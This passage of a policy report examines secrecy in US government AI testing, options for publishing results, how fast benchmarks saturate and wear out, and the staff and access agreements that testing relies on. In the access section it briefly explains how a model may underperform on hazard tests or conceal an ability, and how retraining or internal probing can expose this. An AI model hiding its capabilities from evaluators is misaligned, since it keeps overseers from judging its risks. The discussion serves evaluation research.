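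The centre's work was never fully public. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that NIST's earlier testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency. In May, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

In a letter dated 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers and warn American businesses about insecure Chinese models, and he cited two of the centre's reports on DeepSeek's models. Budd supported the NSA's involvement, so he was asking for more publication, not an end to classified work. He also read the order as letting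 the NSA's director decide when to share assessments. Under the order, the director decides which models qualify, but it is unclear who decides what to share.

The halt was not complete. On 23 July the US centre and AISI jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), about a Chinese model. It included success rates, with 95% confidence intervals, on a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. NIST has also announced guidance that the centre issued under its new name on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation.

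The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) said in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That claim seems too broad, because the centre appears to have stopped only its own reporting on individual models.

### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. Two days later, a White House official confirmed this but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. The administration could therefore have published it without declassifying anything.

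Three of the largest developers, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had reviewed a draft and so had some idea of the rules, while smaller competitors and customers may have had none.

On 3 August five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its policy on restricting access to advanced models. The administration had already made Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, and OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 after talks with officials. The senators warned that under a "black-box" process, customers who feared losing access to American models could choose Chinese ones. They wanted an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary, and a public framework set out in law, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.

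In September the framework was still confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies had to release results or even say who had taken part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, volunteered that his company had submitted Astra and called the process "productive". He did not say what the government had tested or found, so a company thinking of buying Astra could learn almost nothing from his remark. The Center for Democracy and Technology urged the White House to release the framework, and Tim Harper, one of its staff, argued that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law.

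Members of Congress may not find it much easier to get answers. In October Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained that the Commerce Department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years. She gave the department until 6 November to respond (House Science Committee Democrats, *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*, 2026). Her complaint was about the department as a whole, not the testing centre in particular.

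The framework appears to have remained unpublished into December. By then, attention had moved to the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The commitments Reuters listed did not include publishing the auditors' findings.

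The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that an advantage of the accord's public promises is that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, could punish a company for breaking them. But the commission would first have to find out about the broken promise, which is harder if the audits stay private.

### Reasons for and against secrecy

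The administration has not publicly explained the halt in detail. According to the Wall Street Journal's sources, officials were increasingly worried that advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. That concern is a good reason to withhold test tasks and some methods, but a weaker reason to withhold every score.

Confidentiality may also encourage developers to take part. The order promises to protect their intellectual property. A company could also withhold its model if it expected a low score to bring bad publicity. The Congressional Research Service warns that a voluntary system will have gaps if major developers decline to participate. Testing every leading model confidentially might reduce catastrophic risk more than testing half of them publicly.

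Critics worry most about mistakes that nobody outside will catch. Mingyan Liu objects in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to check the work. A secret test can just as easily have a faulty answer key or a poor automated judge as a public one, and fewer people can notice.

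Secrecy also makes political interference harder to rule out. Some critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or tone down the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. They cited no case of this, but without published results, outsiders cannot tell whether a model passed its tests or benefited from its developer's political influence.

The rules are also unclear to outsiders. In June, the Brennan Center asked in *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) what would happen if the 30 days ran out before the government had finished testing, or if officials and the developer disagreed about a fix. Publishing the framework could answer such questions without revealing any test tasks.

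Keeping test results secret creates its own security problem. The Congressional Research Service points out that federal systems holding sensitive details about models and cyber threats could become targets. Someone who broke into them might find information about several companies' models in one place.

### What AISI publishes

AISI also relies on developers' cooperation, but it publishes much more about its hazard tests. Its reports on simulated company networks gave the number of attempts, the success rates and the conditions that made the attacks easier than real ones. The National Cyber Security Centre could therefore cite public evidence when it advised British organisations after the Zero Energy results.

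An attacker could learn from these reports that a capable model can take over such a network for $168. That may encourage some people to try, but they would not learn how to do it from the figure. The warning is probably more useful to most organisations than the encouragement is to attackers.

Developers have continued to work with AISI. Transformer found in July 2026 that OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI, but neither listed any found by the US centre. Developers can therefore keep giving a tester voluntary access when it publishes some of its results, at least if it doesn't reveal everything. AISI also shares its working methods, including in an Engineering Playbook it released in July.

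Summaries are limited as evidence because AISI chooses what to include, and readers cannot tell whether it had a good reason for leaving out an embarrassing result. A developer has an even stronger reason to be selective when it reports AISI's findings in its own document.

### Ways to publish part of the results

A government could publish its methods and error rates but keep the tasks secret. It would describe the subjects, the number of tasks, the model's tools and budget, the scoring rule and the margin of error. Readers could then correct for some mistakes. For the automated judge in the earlier example, which flags 95% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, the true share of harmful answers is

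(reported share − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10)

A reported share of 14.25% therefore means that about 5% of the answers were harmful.

If the tester publishes a test's scores and design but keeps the tasks secret, buyers can use the scores and scientists can criticise the design, while attackers get no tasks to learn from. Scientists still couldn't check whether the tasks measure what the test is named for. The tester could help by publishing a few harmless tasks of similar difficulty. It would also have to withhold any prompts that get dangerous answers from a model.

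Another option is to give the full results to reviewers with security clearance. Liu proposes that the Defense Department designate federally funded research centres, which already have secure premises and suitable staff, as outside assessors. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The review would take up some of the 30 days, but it could catch errors in the secret tasks and answers.

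The proposed reviewers would be less independent of the government because they work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. Adding reviewers from elsewhere, perhaps from AISI, would reduce the problem.

Review by people with security clearances makes hazard assessments more reliable, but it helps buyers only if the reviewers can publish a short verdict. Liu also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. A hospital or water company could then find out whether it might qualify for early access, which it can't do now.

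Delayed publication works best for software flaws, because the owner can fix a flaw before attackers read about it. A natural date to publish a model's scores is the day of its public release, when buyers start making decisions.

Longer delays make the results much less useful to buyers. AISI calculated that the length of software tasks the best models can handle doubles every 4.2 months. At that rate, it will grow to about 2.7 times its starting value during a six-month delay (2^(6/4.2)). Scientists could still use the old results to study trends and check methods. But delay does little to make biological information safe, because a method for making a virus may be just as dangerous a year later.

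Governments could also publish general tests and classify the hazardous ones. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) did something similar in November with a report on Chinese AI models that has public findings and a classified annex. This would give consumers and scientists full access to ordinary results and keep the most dangerous material away from attackers. But firms would not see the hacking scores they need to plan their defences unless the government published a summary.

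The boundary would also be hard to draw. Officials could reasonably put DualChem's chemistry questions on either side. They would probably classify too much, because they can expect blame for releasing something dangerous, while people who miss out on a useful result may never know it existed. A rule that scores are public unless an official gives a written reason would encourage officials to publish more.

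These options can be combined. For most cyber tests, a government could publish scores, general methods and error rates on the day of a model's release and let cleared reviewers examine the tasks. It might be justified in publishing less about the methods of biological tests. Neither arrangement would require keeping the framework secret.

### Secrecy and the dual-purpose argument

People can benefit from a secret programme without seeing its results. Executive Order 14409 also created a clearinghouse to find software vulnerabilities and coordinate patches, and directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. If the clearinghouse finds a flaw in hospital software and the supplier fixes it, patients are safer even if no one publishes a test score. But the hospital still won't know whether an AI model can summarise a consultation accurately.

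Secrecy can also change whether a shared programme is worth its cost. In the earlier invented example, the programme cost 100 and brought benefits of 160 if the gradual-change outlook was right. If secrecy removed more than 60 of those benefits (37.5%), the programme would cost more than it was worth under that outlook and would no longer be a no-regret policy. Nobody has measured how much of the everyday benefit secrecy removes. A classified hazard programme might still be a good investment, but its supporters would have to justify it as national defence to people who may doubt that the danger is real.

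The American programme as a whole can still serve both purposes, because NIST also funds AI measurement outside the testing centre and publishes guidance and named scores from its AITE programme. But AITE would have to cover many more models, including the newest, before buyers could use it to compare products on offer.

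## How fast evaluations go out of date

A published score is useful only while it describes the models people can buy, and many tests stop giving useful scores within a year or two. One reason is saturation, when the best models score too high for the test to distinguish between them. A test also loses value if its answers leak into training data, its questions turn out to contain errors, or people start using AI in ways that differ from its tasks. A government that pays for a test therefore needs to know how long it will stay useful as well as what it will measure.

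### Recent cases

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress. The best model solved about 5% of them at launch in July 2025. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* then reported a score of 13% for GPT-5 Pro, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

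Epoch had corrected the test in the meantime. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records faults in two problems in January 2026, one of them in the grading software. A larger revision in June dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4. Some of the rise may therefore come from a better answer key.

Scores on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles rose even faster. The best model scored 0.5% in March 2026, and less than six months later Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness.

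OpenAI stopped supporting SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, in February 2026 after auditing 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those tasks had faulty checks that rejected correct code, and the leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The faulty tasks make up about 16% of the test, so an excellent programmer who had never seen it might score only 84%. A model that scored higher could have done so partly by remembering which answers the checks accepted. SWE-bench Pro, another coding test, also lost support after an audit.

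Leakage can distort a hazard test in the same way. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a secondary account, says that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities, but 39% on a benchmark rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Historical vulnerabilities often have public explanations that a model can learn from. The new tasks may also be harder, so leakage may not explain the whole gap.

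Tests can also fall behind the way people work. GDPval, OpenAI's September 2025 test of professional tasks, puts every detail a model needs in the prompt. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, in which an agent might have to search about 2,000 files on a mock company takeover. According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, the best model completed only 12% of the work. A company would learn little from a high GDPval score about an agent that has to find its own information.

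METR ran short of long tasks even after adding more. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) described an expansion that raised the number of tasks taking people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Weeks later, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the expanded suite "nearly saturated". Only five of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, so the estimated time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was imprecise, at 12 hours with an upper limit of 60 hours. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

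### How long benchmarks last

The best systematic evidence comes from Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, who studied 60 text-based benchmarks and found 29 of them highly saturated. They take the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, divide it by the standard error of that gap to get *R*, and calculate an index:

*S* = *e*^(−*R*²)

An index near 1 means the top five models' scores are too close to tell apart, and 0.7 or more counts as high. The index can also be high when all five models do badly. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, because a better kind of model might separate the scores again.

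The count of 29 depends heavily on a choice about sample size. To keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error using the square root of the number of questions instead of the full number. If the top score is 90% and the fifth is 88% on 10,000 questions, the index is about 0.82, which is high. With the full 10,000 in the formula, it is practically zero. When they tried the full numbers, only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band out of five, though the ranking of the benchmarks changed little. The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

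Among benchmarks more than five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those released in the past two years, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. The figures may also make old tests look better than they are, because most benchmarks were included only if they appeared in several developers' reports, which leaves out tests that people quickly abandoned.

Benchmarks with more questions and those written by experts tended to stay useful for longer. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so this result is a weak reason to publish a test's tasks.

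Practitioners give similar lifetimes. The host of Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* says most benchmarks last months and very good ones a year or two. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, says GPQA, the set of hard science questions, lasted about two years. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine tests in the company's current index and 14 "legacy" tests, including GPQA's hardest subset.

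### Valuing a test that wears out

A government can treat a test as an asset that depreciates. If the test brings benefits of *v* a year at first and this yearly benefit halves every *h* years, it brings *v* × 2^(−*t*/*h*) a year after *t* years. With a discount rate *r*, which makes later benefits count for less, the total value of all future benefits is

*V* = *v* / (ln 2/*h* + *r*)

The figures below are invented. They assume a first-year rate of benefit of £1.5m, a discount rate of 3.5% and a building cost of £2m.

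| Half-life | Value of the test | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | £1.06m | −£0.94m |
| 1 year | £2.06m | £0.06m |
| 3 years | £5.64m | £3.64m |

A test with a half-life of one year roughly breaks even. The discount rate hardly affects this result, since a rate of zero would raise the test's value only to £2.16m.

Delay matters much more. If models keep improving during the six months it takes to build a test with a one-year half-life, the test starts with only 71% of its planned benefit, and its value, measured at the start of the project, falls to about £1.43m. Burnham recommends releasing a small sample of the hardest tasks early and stopping development if models can already do them.

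He also argues that a test can be useful even if the best model scores 100% on the day of its release, because the result replaces a vague impression of progress with a number. That is true of the first result, but such a test can't be used to rank next year's models. The formula also assumes that a test's value declines smoothly, but an audit can destroy most of that value in a day, and repairs can restore some of it.

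### Why replacements cost more

Harder tasks usually take longer, and testers can't interpret a model's results until someone has timed people doing the same tasks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a personal post by a METR researcher, estimates the cost of doing this for 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. Having two people attempt each task would take 3,200 hours and probably cost more than $1m, excluding the cost of writing the tasks. The price of GPQA, an earlier benchmark, was about $100,000, which shocked many academics in 2024.

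If the length of tasks that models can complete keeps doubling about every four months, a test will need tasks eight times as long to stay useful for another year. Each 32-hour task would become a 256-hour task, or more than six working weeks. Timing two people on each of 50 such tasks would take 25,600 hours and cost over $8m at the same rate of pay. Testers can use fewer tasks or have experts estimate the times, but this makes the results less precise.

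Some designs avoid part of this cost. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch and METR, an AI system receives the documentation for an existing program and a copy it can run but whose code it can't read, and has to rebuild the program. Testers can raise the difficulty by choosing larger programs, which range from about ten lines of code to potentially millions. Even so, Tom Adamczewski, who developed it, said models had mastered many of the early tasks before its release. The benchmark also covers only software with a precise specification, while many jobs begin with a customer who isn't sure what to ask for.

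Software can write some new questions. *EternalMath* (2026) turns theorems from recent research into problems with answers that a program can check, so people only need to audit the results. By comparison, Humanity's Last Exam, a test across many academic subjects, drew on nearly 1,000 experts and a $500,000 prize pool. But few subjects outside mathematics and programming allow such reliable automatic checks.

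Evaluators could also use judges who already assess human work. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) points to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as students' solutions. Journals and writing contests could do the same. Judging takes more time per answer but doesn't require a fixed answer key.

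AI can also help people build tests, and Adamczewski guesses that it doubles his speed. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations themselves, its staff judged none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI may be better at writing the code for a test than at deciding what to test.

### The shortage of expert test-writers

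*On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (2026) lists four skills needed to create a benchmark: knowledge of the subject, machine learning engineering, statistics and software development. Few people have all four, so most tests need a team. For example, a test of how well a model extracts medical terms from Mexican health records needs a practising clinician to decide the right answers, and others to write the scoring, choose a representative sample and package the software.

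According to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026), the shortage is worse for hard questions. The paper treats a question as most informative when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best models and none of it has leaked. In item response theory, the information a question provides about a model's ability is *P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the chance of a correct answer. That is 0.25 when the chance is 50% and 0.0475 when it is 95%. A hundred questions that a model has a 95% chance of answering correctly therefore provide about as much information about its ability as 19 questions that it has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

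Esposito and Zhang expect the cost of well-matched questions to rise faster and faster as models improve, because fewer people can write them. They support this with pay data on more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance who do AI training and evaluation work through micro1, a recruitment platform. On average, this work paid 15–25% more per hour than their main jobs. The premium was 35–50% for the top quarter by task difficulty and scarcity of credentials. Adjusted for field, credentials and experience, the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest.

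Esposito is chief economist at micro1, which earns money by supplying these experts, so he has an interest in the conclusion. The data also cover many kinds of task besides writing benchmark questions. Even if the figures are right, a 50% pay premium adds far less to the cost of a test than tasks that take eight times as long. On this evidence, the number of hours matters more than the rate of pay, unless the few people who could write the questions would refuse any rate on offer.

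Esposito and Zhang base their case for public funding on the public-good problem, not on the pay data. A benchmark's owner captures only part of the benchmark's value to society, and so spends too little on new questions. Esposito and Zhang want publicly funded institutes, independent of developers, to maintain pools of secret questions. The institutes would publish who wrote the questions, how they checked for leaks and when they retire old questions.

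### What remains when the tasks wear out

Much of the money spent on a test pays for things that outlast its questions. METR built its own testing software in 2023 but has since moved to AISI's Inspect, which works with new tasks as easily as old ones. Records of how long people spent on a task also stay valid when a better model arrives, and trained staff can apply what they learned to the next test.

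Archived results become more useful as they accumulate. METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models with its expanded suite, which kept old and new models on the same scale. Epoch had saved the answers from earlier runs, so it could regrade them after finding the fault in its grading software. A government should therefore require grant-holders to keep the full outputs of each run, including answers that no longer seem useful.

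Testers can also use a saturated benchmark to measure something else. CORE-Bench tests whether AI agents can reproduce published research, and *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir et al., 2026) used it to measure how much AI helps people do the same work. People finished about twice as fast with AI. The true speedup is probably larger, because a fifth of the attempts without AI ran out of time.

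These lasting parts make short-lived tests easier to justify. In the invented example, a test that costs £2m needs a half-life of nearly 12 months to break even. If software and methods from the first version cut the cost of the next to £1m, that one breaks even with a half-life of less than six months. Since hazard tests and everyday tests can share much of this software, each can benefit from money spent on the other.

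### Do everyday tests last longer?

Everyday tests will probably last longer. A hospital often compares a product with a fixed standard, so its test can stay useful even after every product passes. If an update makes a transcription tool worse, for example, the old test can catch the fault. Akhtar and colleagues note that saturation of a valid test can be good news, because it means models have mastered the task.

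Hazard testers often want to rule out a danger, but they can't do that with a test the model passes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of the tests Anthropic had used to rule out its next level of risk from automated research. According to the METR researcher's post, Anthropic then relied on a survey of 16 of its own researchers, who said the model could not fully replace an entry-level colleague. The researcher predicts that by mid-2027, if progress continues at its current rate, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will rule out dangerous capabilities in the newest models. Public testers have the same problem. Two OpenAI models have already mastered AISI's Zero Energy cyber range.

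A saturated hazard test can still show when cheaper models, or models that anyone can download, reach the same level. It can also show whether new safeguards stop a model from using abilities it is known to have.

Everyday tests can also go out of date quickly. The legacy tests at Artificial Analysis include two for customer service, one in telecoms and one in banking. A test about energy bills needs new answers whenever tariffs change.

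Akhtar and colleagues tested six hypotheses, but none concerned a benchmark's purpose, so it is plausible but unproven that everyday tests last longer than hazard tests. If they do, the difference in value could be large. In the invented example, a hazard test with a six-month half-life would need initial benefits more than five times as high to be worth as much as an everyday test with a three-year half-life. Someone who thinks catastrophe is a real possibility may well believe that the hazard test's initial benefits are that high.

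### Paying for upkeep

A one-off grant can pay for building a test but leave nobody to correct its errors, and it may be too small even to build the test. The largest grant in the UK's AI security research programme is £200,000, which would pay for about a quarter of the timing work in METR's 32-hour example.

Suppose the invented test with a one-year half-life is used for five years. Without upkeep, its benefits are worth about £2.01m, barely more than the cost of building it. If spending £0.8m a year on new questions and repairs keeps its benefits at £1.5m a year, the benefits minus upkeep are worth about £3.21m. In this example, upkeep is worth paying for if it costs less than about £1.06m a year.

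The upkeep budget also has to cover running the test on new models, because a good test that nobody has run on the model for sale is as little use to a buyer as a saturated one. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that limited capacity may cause it to measure some models late or skip them. ARC Prize's standard run of Astra cost $26,000.

Akhtar and colleagues recommend deciding at the design stage when to revise or retire a benchmark. A funder could make this a condition of the grant and release the upkeep money each year only if the test still distinguishes between models or checks a standard that people use. Otherwise, the funder might keep paying for a test mainly out of habit.

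AISI's original funding is flat at £60m a year, so it will buy fewer new frontier tests each year if replacement costs keep rising. Burnham suggests thinking of benchmark spending as a share of AI companies' revenue. A budget set this way would grow with the industry, but it would also shrink if revenue fell in a downturn, even if the models remained just as dangerous or unreliable.

Developers might build many of these tests anyway, in which case public money would partly replace theirs. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and SemiAnalysis created GDPx with 14 specialist partners, apparently without needing a government grant. A developer also needs hard tasks to find out whether its next model has improved.

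However, a developer that pays for a test may want privileged access to it. OpenAI had exclusive access to 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems and their solutions. There is no sign that this helped GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that Epoch had held back. The difference was not statistically significant. Outsiders could check this only because Epoch had held back those 20 problems.

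Developers also have little reason to keep reporting a test once it stops helping them sell a model. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* promoted the model's scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, ARC-AGI-3 and ExploitBench. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* listed launch graphs for GPT-6.2. The list includes an internal OpenAI test but none of those three. Dropping saturated tests is reasonable, but it interrupts the record a government would need to follow a trend.

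Private testers may also neglect tasks that matter to public services. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) found no agent benchmark that met all the needs of public bodies, though it used a language model to classify papers, and the model's judgements did not always match those of human reviewers. SemiAnalysis left government out of GDPx because it expected early AI revenue to come from other fields. Public money would therefore add most by paying for tasks from public services, questions held back from developers, audits of widely used tests, and repeated runs that keep a long record intact.

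## Government staff and access to models

Test tasks often become obsolete within two years, but the people who build and run them keep what they learn. The longest-lasting products of a public programme may therefore be staff who understand AI systems and agreements that let them test those systems. However, staff can resign, and developers that give access voluntarily can withdraw it.

### What each level of access allows

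Testers can have four broad levels of access to a model, and each answers different questions.

| What the tester gets | Everyday question it helps answer | Hazard question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the product on sale | Does the chatbot quote the right tariff? | Can a user get dangerous help despite the safeguards? |
| Queries with safeguards off | Do the filters block harmless requests? | How much could the model help if its safeguards failed? |
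| Internal workings | Does a recruitment tool respond to hidden signs of age? | Is the model concealing an ability? |
| The developer's records | Which update made the product worse? | Did the training data include the test answers? |

Anyone can buy the first level of access, and it is enough for most tests of everyday reliability because it is what customers use. But it can give misleading results in tests for hazards. Suppose a model can correctly answer 60% of a set of dangerous questions, but its filters block 95% of them at random. The tester sees correct answers to only 3% (0.6 × 0.05). A weak model with no filters could get the same score, but only the first model becomes much more dangerous if someone bypasses the filters. Testers can distinguish the two models by testing them with the safeguards off.

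A model may still perform below its ability on a test when its safeguards are off. A tester who has the model's parameters can briefly retrain it on similar tasks and test it again. A jump in its score would suggest that the first test missed some of its ability. The tester can also study the signals inside the model as it works, though researchers cannot yet interpret these reliably enough to prove that a model is hiding something. Developers' records contain facts that testers cannot learn by querying the model, such as how many users have tried to misuse it.

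*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) describes AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for third-party evaluations. Evaluators must at least be able to put open-ended queries to the model, and should ideally have access to its internal workings. They also need enough computing power and time, and the freedom to choose their methods and present their results.

### Agreements with developers

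The US centre signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that the new agreements cover tests before and after a model's release, along with related research. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), developers may also supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. This wording appears to leave the choice to the developer.

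These agreements give the centre access that a buyer could not get, but mainly for national security testing, as the title of NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, indicates. A specialist who wanted to use the same early access to check a model for bias against older job applicants might need a new agreement.

The centre renegotiated the 2024 agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The agreements have survived a change of president and the renaming of the centre, which is some evidence that such agreements can last, but their terms changed.

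A spokesperson told Axios that the updated versions were memoranda of understanding. Such documents usually record what each side intends to do and are not enforceable in court. If these follow the usual form, a developer could refuse to supply its next model without breaking the law, and the government could also withdraw.

The White House soon told the centre to take down its announcement of the May agreements while officials completed the executive order on AI testing, according to the Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. Taking down the announcement did not cancel the agreements, and the centre continued to test models. But the order gave security officials a larger role, so developers could reasonably be unsure who would test their next models.

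AISI's access is also voluntary. AISI says its close work with companies gives it privileged access to their models before release and to how they develop them. It could therefore learn some of what the developers' records contain, although a company can still choose what to show.

### Numbers, backgrounds and pay

The AI Security Institute lists more than 100 technical staff from industry, universities and nonprofits. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, once led OpenAI's governance team. Between them, the chief scientist and research director have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

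The American centre is much smaller. At an assumed $250,000 a year per employee for pay, benefits and overheads, its $10m allocation would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Its recent leaders have also had different backgrounds. Chris Fall, director from April to July 2026, has a doctorate in neuroscience and ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, according to Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*. This background is useful for running a laboratory but does not include building AI models.

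Federal pay makes specialists hard to recruit. The Federation of American Scientists says that new PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most federal employees, and senior researchers earn at least five times the cap. Federal hiring rules also slow recruitment, and researchers who own shares in private AI companies are harder for the government to employ.

AISI describes itself as a startup within government, but its public profile does not give pay scales or the number of people who leave. The Associated Press mentions departures from the American centre without saying how many. It is therefore unclear which institute keeps its staff longer.

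Staff turnover matters a great deal if people are meant to be the lasting product of the funding. If a quarter of a team leaves each year, half of the original staff will be gone after about 2.4 years, not much longer than a good benchmark lasts. At 10% a year, it takes about 6.6 years. A team of 40 that loses ten people a year and takes six months to replace each one will also have five vacancies on average. Better pay could therefore be a good investment even if it meant hiring fewer people, and so could written procedures that help new staff take over.

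### The US centre's leadership and reporting line

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the centre, but he was out within four days. According to the Wall Street Journal's sources, the White House abruptly asked him to resign, and some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports instead that Burns was still completing the hiring process when the department chose Fall. In both accounts, which rely on unnamed sources, the government quickly abandoned its first choice.

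Fall resigned in July, after about three months. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* said the administration had not disclosed why. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* counted him as the third testing chief to leave in about a year. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became the centre's acting head. Raman still held both roles in November.

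The White House's involvement grew over the same period. In October Reuters relayed a report by the news website The Information that, about six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre. They were Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House would have them report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

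On 8 November, the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which it did not name. Its sources were two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The centre remains part of the Commerce Department, so the reported change concerns who directs its staff in practice.

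Working close to political leaders is not unusual in itself. AISI is part of a government department, Leung is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and AISI's director is interim. But AISI still publishes reports on particular models, which gives its staff some protection if a superior asks them to tone down a finding. Staff at the American centre have mostly lacked that protection since the halt in June.

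### Work that serves both purposes

Specialists can use their knowledge of models in many jobs besides testing. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. The restrictions lasted nearly three weeks. Financial Express cites a Politico report that Fall held talks with senior Anthropic executives about restoring access. A foreign company that relied on Fable 5 for customer service needed a quick and competent decision as much as the security officials did.

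The centre has also assessed Chinese models, including GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. American companies increasingly use cheaper Chinese models, so a weakness that would worry an intelligence agency could also expose a shop's customer records. However, NDTV notes that the centre has disclosed little about how it evaluates language models, which makes its assessments harder for buyers to use.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes similar sharing on a larger scale. Its proposed national laboratory would evaluate models regularly, help write buying guidelines for federal agencies, support technical standards, advise on export controls and respond to urgent security problems. For example, a tester who knows that an agent often invents missing information could help a benefits office write a contract that requires checks, and could warn a security agency not to rely on that agent's reports.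 The proposal is plausible because the jobs need much of the same knowledge, but they also compete for the same people's time, so work on the buying guidelines will probably be delayed when a dangerous model appears.

Both institutes already do some work that extends beyond extreme danger. AISI studies how AI could influence people's views and how society can cope as AI spreads through important industries. Its specialists also helped other parts of government search public code for flaws. Britain therefore gets some everyday benefit from staff it hired mainly to study severe risks.

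### How a security remit moves staff away from everyday harms

In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, Serena Oduro (2025), a policy manager at the research group Data & Society, traces the loss of work on everyday reliability to the Biden administration. In November 2023, NIST held a workshop on the planned safety institute and proposed a working group on "Society and Technology". Oduro says she asked for all the working groups to consider bias and discrimination, because these problems also affect evaluation and red-teaming. The organisers did not act on this, and the proposed group became "Safety & Security".

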